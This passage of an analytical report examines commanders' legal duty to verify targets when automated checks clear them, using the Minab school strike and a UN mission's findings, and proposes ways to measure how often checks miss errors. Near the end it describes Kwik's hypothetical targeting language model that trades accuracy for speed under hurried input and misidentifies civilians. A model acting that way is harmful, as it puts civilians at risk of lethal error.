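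Wolf's reasoning supports the same conclusion. He argues that an attacker must take precautions even when choosing how to classify targets, and he sees no inherent reason for software to wrongly mark more civilians as targets than people do. If software reduced mistakes without imposing an unacceptable burden, an attacker who insisted on doing all the classification by hand might be breaking the law.

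Suppose software compares 1,000 targets with public maps and recent images and flags 60, of which ten are wrong and 50 are valid. Reviewing the 60 at 30 minutes each takes 30 hours, or three hours for every wrong target found. Few commanders planning an attack could call that impracticable. They would have a stronger case if their troops were under fire or if the software flagged 600 valid targets.

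Even if the law required commanders to run an automated check, a target that passed it would not necessarily have been verified well enough to meet the duty to take precautions. In the earlier example, the check that shared the nominating system's false record still caught 18 of 50 wrong targets. A commander might have to run that check for the errors it catches and, since it missed the other 32, might also have to take further steps to verify the targets it clears.

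The law is less clear on whether a government must buy or build a check it doesn't have. The duty to verify applies to people who plan or decide on attacks, and an officer can't use software his government doesn't have. But the committee also said that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence. A rich country whose analysts record corrections in a tool that isn't connected to the target database would struggle to call that system effective.

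### Three clearances for the same warehouse

Suppose an automated check clears a warehouse for attack in each of three cases. In the first, the software uses last week's imagery and a current property register, neither of which was used to nominate the building. In the second, it rereads the database entry that led to the nomination. In the third, an analyst had already written that the building looked like a furniture depot, but nobody had read her note.

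| Basis of the clearance | Jensen: was the analysis adequate? | Wolf: did the force take precautions with the software? | Human Rights Watch: could people still judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, independent data | Probably, on the building's use | Yes, if the command knows how often the check misses errors | Yes, if someone had time to assess the evidence |
| The nominating database | No, if better data were available | No, if a better method was feasible | Probably not, and self-imposed haste is no excuse |
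| Any data, with a warning unread | No, if someone could reasonably have found the note | No, if searching the notes was feasible | No, because the person approving lacked the key fact |

These applications extend each argument to a case its author did not discuss. Even with independent data, the check would address only what the building is, not whether the expected harm is acceptable. A good check is also sometimes wrong, so the building could turn out to be civilian even though the attacker had taken every feasible precaution.

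Rereading the nominating database might be acceptable in an emergency, such as when rockets are about to leave the warehouse and the commander has no other source. He would have great difficulty justifying it for a fixed target on a list that staff compiled months ago.

An attacker must cancel an attack when it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military. That isn't apparent to a commander who never saw an analyst's note warning of this. But the duty to verify the target applies earlier. If searching analysts' notes takes seconds, failing to do so could breach that duty even if the commander didn't know the note existed.

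The analyst may have a duty too. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations that Jensen cites, holds that people other than planners must take appropriate steps if they learn that a target is protected. Its reasoning applies just as well to bombs. An analyst who files a remark in a tool that no commander reads may not have done enough, unless she had good reason to think the tool would pass the remark on.

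### The UN mission's finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published the most detailed legal finding so far on the school strike. The mission concluded that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the building was military, according to The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War*.

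Besides finding a failure to take precautions, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* quotes the mission's view that the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission considered that US forces were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

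Investigators interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, photographs and videos. They noted that features identifying the building as a school, including a sign, were public before the strike. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission also took the repeated hits as evidence that the school was the intended point of impact, and that it cited statements by President Trump and Secretary Hegseth dismissing measures to protect civilians.

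The repeated hits show that the missiles went where planners had aimed them, but not that the planners knew the building was a school, because a planner who believed it was a naval store would have aimed at the same place. The mission's case for recklessness therefore depends much more on what the officers knew about the age and quality of their data. General statements by politicians are weaker evidence of what a particular officer knew.

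According to The Times of Israel, the mission reasoned that the attack was indiscriminate because the attackers had failed to establish that the building was military. The strike was precise, but precision gives civilians no protection if nobody has checked what is at the coordinates.

The mission based its finding on "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. It can't bring criminal cases, though courts may use its evidence. The headline *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reflects that standard better than Truthout's statement that the mission "concluded that the U.S. committed war crimes".

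The Pentagon declined to comment on the report and said its own investigation was continuing. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Neither statement addressed the evidence about the database. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the mission had written to Washington three times without getting an answer.

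### Honest and reasonable mistakes

American investigators had reportedly described the strike as a common human error in wartime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) rejected that description in March. Sarah Yager, the organization's Washington director, said the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

The disagreement is partly about the rule itself. According to Just Security, the law sets an objective test: the target must actually be military. The United States qualifies this test, holding that an attacker complies by acting on an honest and reasonable belief that the target is lawful, because commanders can act only on the information they have.

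Under the American reading, the case therefore depends on whether the belief was reasonable. Völkerrechtsblog cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who argues that journalists identified the school from public sources, so military staff should have been able to do the same. Just Security adds that failing to take feasible precautions is a separate violation. An officer could have sincerely believed that the building was a naval facility and still have broken the duty to verify it.

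An automated clearance would support a claim of reasonable mistake only if relying on it was reasonable. An officer could cite a tested check that used current data, but would have little basis for relying on a clearance drawn from a ten-year-old entry if the target folder also contained an image of a soccer pitch.

By contrast, if software records that an officer saw a warning flag and approved the target anyway, he will find it hard to claim that he had no reason for doubt. This could tempt a command to avoid installing checks or to switch off their logs. A duty to use available checks would remove some of that temptation, because the command would also have to explain a missing check.

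Whether ignoring a warning makes an officer reckless depends on the warning's content. CNN's sources said commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, which is less specific than a warning that a particular building was a school. Suppose, as before, that four of 400 targets with old records are wrong. An officer who approves one of them has a 1 percent chance of error, which he might not consider substantial. But if each target instead has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, an officer who approves all 400 has about a 98 percent chance of approving at least one wrong target. It therefore matters a great deal whether a court would consider each approval separately or the whole list.

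A Just Security article published early in the military inquiry described a war crimes conviction as unlikely. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake caused by an old database entry would fall well short of that standard. The UN mission relied on recklessness instead, so its conclusion about whether the strike was a crime could differ from the article's even if they agreed on every fact. The United States is also not a party to the Rome Statute.

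Just Security considers American military law a more realistic route. A court-martial can convict a service member of dereliction of duty for negligently failing to do a job that he knew, or should have known, was his. Prosecutors would not have to prove that he meant to hit a school, but they would have to identify whose job it was to correct the record, which could be difficult when several reviewers had left the label as it was.

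## How the independence of a check could be measured

An officer who relied on an automated clearance can defend that decision more easily if someone had already measured how often the check was wrong. Supporters and critics of automated checks disagree mostly about how many wrong targets a check misses, and whether it misses more when it shares data with the nominating system. A command can test both, and the results would settle much of the argument.

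### A record of what each check read

Before running any tests, a command could have the software attach a short record to every clearance. It would list each source the check read, the age of the evidence, and whether the source also fed the nomination. For the port-town warehouse that is really a furniture depot, the record might look like this:

| Source | Age of the evidence | Did it also feed the nomination? |
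|---|---|---|
| Database entry, "naval store" | Four years | Yes |
| Intelligence summary from last week | Four years, because it repeats the entry | Yes |
| Satellite image of trucks | One week | Yes |
| No-strike list | One month | No, but it comes from the same database |

A reviewer could see in under a minute that this clearance adds almost nothing to the nomination, even without knowing what the building was. The age column has to show when somebody last obtained new evidence. If it showed when somebody last edited the file, the intelligence summary would look only a week old.

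Such a record can show that a check is not independent, but it can't prove that a check is independent, because it would not reveal a common origin that nobody recorded or an assumption that both programs share.

### Inserting known errors

Staff can measure a miss rate by giving the check targets they know to be wrong. Suppose they insert 300 and the check flags them all. The true miss rate may still be above zero, because a check that occasionally misses an error could have been lucky. If the miss rate is p, the chance of missing none of the 300 is

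(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1 percent, this comes to about 5 percent. Staff can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 percent. To show that it is below 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 inserted errors without a miss.

The result applies only to errors of the kind they inserted. If all 300 were mistyped coordinates, the test says nothing about outdated records. A mixed test is more informative:

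| Kind of error | Inserted | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped coordinates | 100 | 0 |
| Site on the no-strike list | 100 | 2 |
| Outdated database record | 100 | 88 |
| Total | 300 | 90 |

The overall miss rate of 30 percent is nearly meaningless because it depends on the mix of errors. With ten outdated records instead of 100, the same software would have missed about 5 percent of the errors. A command should therefore ask for the miss rate for each kind of error.

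Where staff put the error also matters. If they write "naval store" in a target folder but leave "furniture depot" in the database, the check will compare the two and flag the conflict. At Minab the database itself was wrong. To imitate that, staff would have to change the entries in a test copy of the database, run the nominating software on the copy, and pass its nominations to the check. Using a copy keeps the false entries out of real target lists.

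Suppose staff relabel 200 civilian buildings as military, the software nominates 120 of them, and the check clears 108. Staff then restore the correct entries and submit the same 120 buildings with a different mistake, such as a wrong description in the folder, and the check clears 12. It missed 90 percent of the errors it shared with the nominating system and 10 percent of the others, so it is far from independent of outdated records. The buildings were the same both times, so harder cases can't explain the difference.

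US Department of Defense rules already contain part of this method. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, requires an independent set of test data that developers never see and that shares no items with the data used to train or tune the model. The set must allow for erroneous inputs and include unfamiliar examples. It should also grow over time, so testers could add cases like Minab as they come to light.

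But a tester could follow that rule and still miss shared errors. A thousand unused entries from the old intelligence database would share no items with the training data, yet the same analysts might have mislabelled both. The correct answers for the test have to come from outside the database.

### Giving cleared targets to a separate team

When staff insert errors to test a check, they can include only the kinds they think of. A random sample of cleared targets should contain the errors that occur in practice, in roughly their usual proportions. A separate team could identify each building in the sample from fresh data before opening the target folder, then compare its answer with the clearance.

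If the team examines 600 cleared targets and finds three wrong, the estimated error rate is 0.5 percent, though with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.3 percent. At half an hour per target, the work would take 300 hours. Spread over the 38 days in which US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran, that is about 16 targets a day, a full day's work for one person. Collecting new imagery or calling local organisations would add to the work, but the total would still be small for a campaign of that size.

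The command must choose the sample at random, because staff who pick their own cases may pick easy ones. It could include a larger share of targets with old records, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the overall rate. The team should finish before the attack, so that any error it finds stops a strike as well as improving the estimate.

The team will miss some errors too. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution would work here. Two teams examine the same 600 targets without consulting each other. If one finds six errors, the other finds five, and three appear on both lists, the estimated total is

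6 × 5 / 3 = 10

The teams found eight different errors between them, so about two remain. But the formula assumes that the teams' mistakes are unrelated. If both teams relied on the same old map, they would tend to find and miss the same errors, and the estimate of two would be too low.

### Comparing clearances with what strikes hit

An investigation after an attack can establish what was in a building that the check had cleared. This can reveal errors that neither the testers nor the separate team had anticipated, but by then people may have died.

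The main weakness is that nobody investigates most strikes closely. If five of 1,000 cleared targets were wrong and investigators learned of only one, the apparent error rate would be 0.1 percent instead of 0.5 percent. Errors that killed few people would be the most likely to go unnoticed. A command could reduce this bias by fully investigating a random sample of strikes, but its staff often can't visit enemy territory. The method also misses valid targets that the check wrongly flagged and the commander then dropped.

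Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, points out that most reviews after an attack cover whether the force achieved its objective or needs to strike again, and rarely cover harm to civilians. To show why commands need to pool their findings, Kwik imagines several platoons using drones that mistake people in a regional style of dress for targets. Each commander sees one incident and blames bad luck, but a combined report would show the pattern within the month.

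The same could happen with false clearances. Twenty units might each find one and think little of it, but anyone reading a shared log could see that 18 of the 20 came from records more than five years old. Kwik suggests that AI systems log all their inputs and outputs, like an airliner's flight recorder. For a check, the most useful part of that log would be the record of sources attached to each clearance.

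### A limit on daily approvals

Once a command has an error rate, it can work out how many wrong strikes to expect:

expected wrong strikes = error rate × number of strikes

If 0.5 percent of cleared targets are wrong, 200 strikes would hit one wrong target on average, and 1,000 would hit five. A commander willing to accept an average of one wrong strike a day would have to stop at 200 strikes a day. Some days would still have no wrong strikes, and others two or more.

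Without a limit on daily strikes, faster software increases the number of wrong strikes even when the error rate stays the same, and nobody has to decide that the increase is acceptable. A limit would also give commanders a reason to want good tests. A cautious command would base its limit on the highest plausible error rate. With three errors in a sample of 600, the estimated rate is 0.5 percent, but the highest plausible rate is about 1.3 percent, which would allow only 77 strikes a day. With 30 errors in a sample of 6,000, the estimate would be the same, but the highest plausible rate would fall to about 0.7 percent and the limit would rise to about 147. Correcting old records would raise the limit further.

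If missile launchers appear after a command has used up its 200 approvals, holding fire could lead to more deaths than one wrong strike would. The limit therefore can't be absolute, but attacks on fixed sites can usually wait. A command could exempt launchers that are about to fire and apply the limit to fixed sites, or require the separate team to examine every fixed site above the limit. It would need to define the exemption narrowly, since officers in a hurry can describe almost any target as urgent.

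A simple count also treats all errors alike, although bombing an empty depot is far less serious than bombing a school. Some people would object to any figure that seems to authorise a daily mistake, but a force that strikes 1,000 targets and doesn't measure its errors is also accepting mistakes, without knowing how many.

### What the Pentagon tests

The 2024 manual requires testers to evaluate AI together with its human operators and to measure how often the system does its job correctly. As issued, it does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, so it would not cover a check that used a language model to read aid agencies' reports. The Pentagon said it would extend the manual when test procedures for generative AI matured. The necessary methods and tools are "still emerging", according to the page about *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled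 Systems* from the Pentagon office that oversees earlier stages of testing.

The office behind the manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has lost most of its staff. It is the Pentagon's independent judge of whether new systems work in realistic conditions. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the figures from a GAO audit. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The office was back up to 45 posts by September. Over the same fiscal year, the list of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173, partly because some had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. That leaves nearly four programs for every post, up from about two.

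GAO (2026) concluded that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth" of oversight. Ending a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO found a greater risk that faulty systems would reach troops, but no confirmed case of this happening.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the Pentagon can't independently test generative AI on the scale it needs. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They report that the Pentagon's strategy calls for adopting leading AI models within 30 days of release and depends largely on suppliers' own performance tests. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Kane and Chaudhry say that by August 2026 all three deadlines had passed and the Pentagon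 had set up none of them.

Thirty days would be enough to run 300 inserted errors through a new model if staff had prepared the errors in advance. It would be too short to learn much from strikes, because investigations can take months. The Department of War has promised to test its new targeting agents, but its announcement sets no acceptable error rate or date for publishing results.

### What the public can see

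In the most recent public test of Maven that Kane and Chaudhry cite, conducted by the XVIII Airborne Corps in 2024, the software identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. It may have improved a great deal since then. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody, inside or outside the program, can say how many of its identifications in the Iran campaign were correct, though insiders may have classified figures.

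Those tests measured how well Maven recognised objects, not how often a check clears a wrong target. No false clearance rate is public for Palantir's Collateral Concern Check or for the functions the company added to Maven after Minab.

The Pentagon has also become less open about testing in general. On 30 July 2026, its operational test office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish these reports online. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation.

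The security concern is reasonable for some test results. Revealing that a check approves any building with a certain kind of roof as a target would help an enemy who wanted to provoke a strike on civilians. A single figure, such as the share of outdated records the check missed, would probably be much harder to exploit. The Pentagon could publish that figure and keep the individual cases secret.

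### Legal reviews and repeated assessment

Lawyers examine some new military technology before forces use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) argues that the requirement covers software such as Lavender and the Gospel, because such software directly affects a force's ability to attack even when people make the final decision. By the same reasoning, the requirement would probably cover software that checks nominations.

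The United States is not bound by the article. Its policy is to review only weapons and weapon systems, so it may not review a separate checking program. Buchan adds that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews and that they usually keep the results secret. A reviewer can attach conditions to a system's use. For a check, one condition might be that a clearance is invalid if it relies on a record more than two years old.

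Buchan and Kwik disagree about when to repeat a review. Buchan would require a new one only after a material change to the system or a change in the state's legal obligations. Kwik wants reviews to be provisional and to continue after a force starts using the software, with staff actively collecting data on how it performs. He describes an imaginary language model that advises on targets. When officers type in a hurry, it puts speed ahead of accuracy and misidentifies civilians. The model already behaved this way before the first review, so a rule that required a new review only after a modification would never trigger one.

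Kwik's approach suits automated checks better, because a check can get worse while its software stays the same. If 2 percent of a database's entries are out of date this year and 10 percent are in five years, a check that uses the database will clear more wrong targets, and a command would notice only if it repeated its tests.

Kwik presents the scheme as good practice and doesn't claim that the law requires it. He accepts that tracking civilian harm after every attack could divert staff and surveillance from other work. He also expects a formal review to take longer than a month to respond to a new fault, so commanders would have to act before anyone had fully explained it. He advises them to assume the broadest plausible cause. If two false clearances came from old naval records, a commander following that advice would stop relying on clearances based on old records of any kind until engineers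 found the fault.
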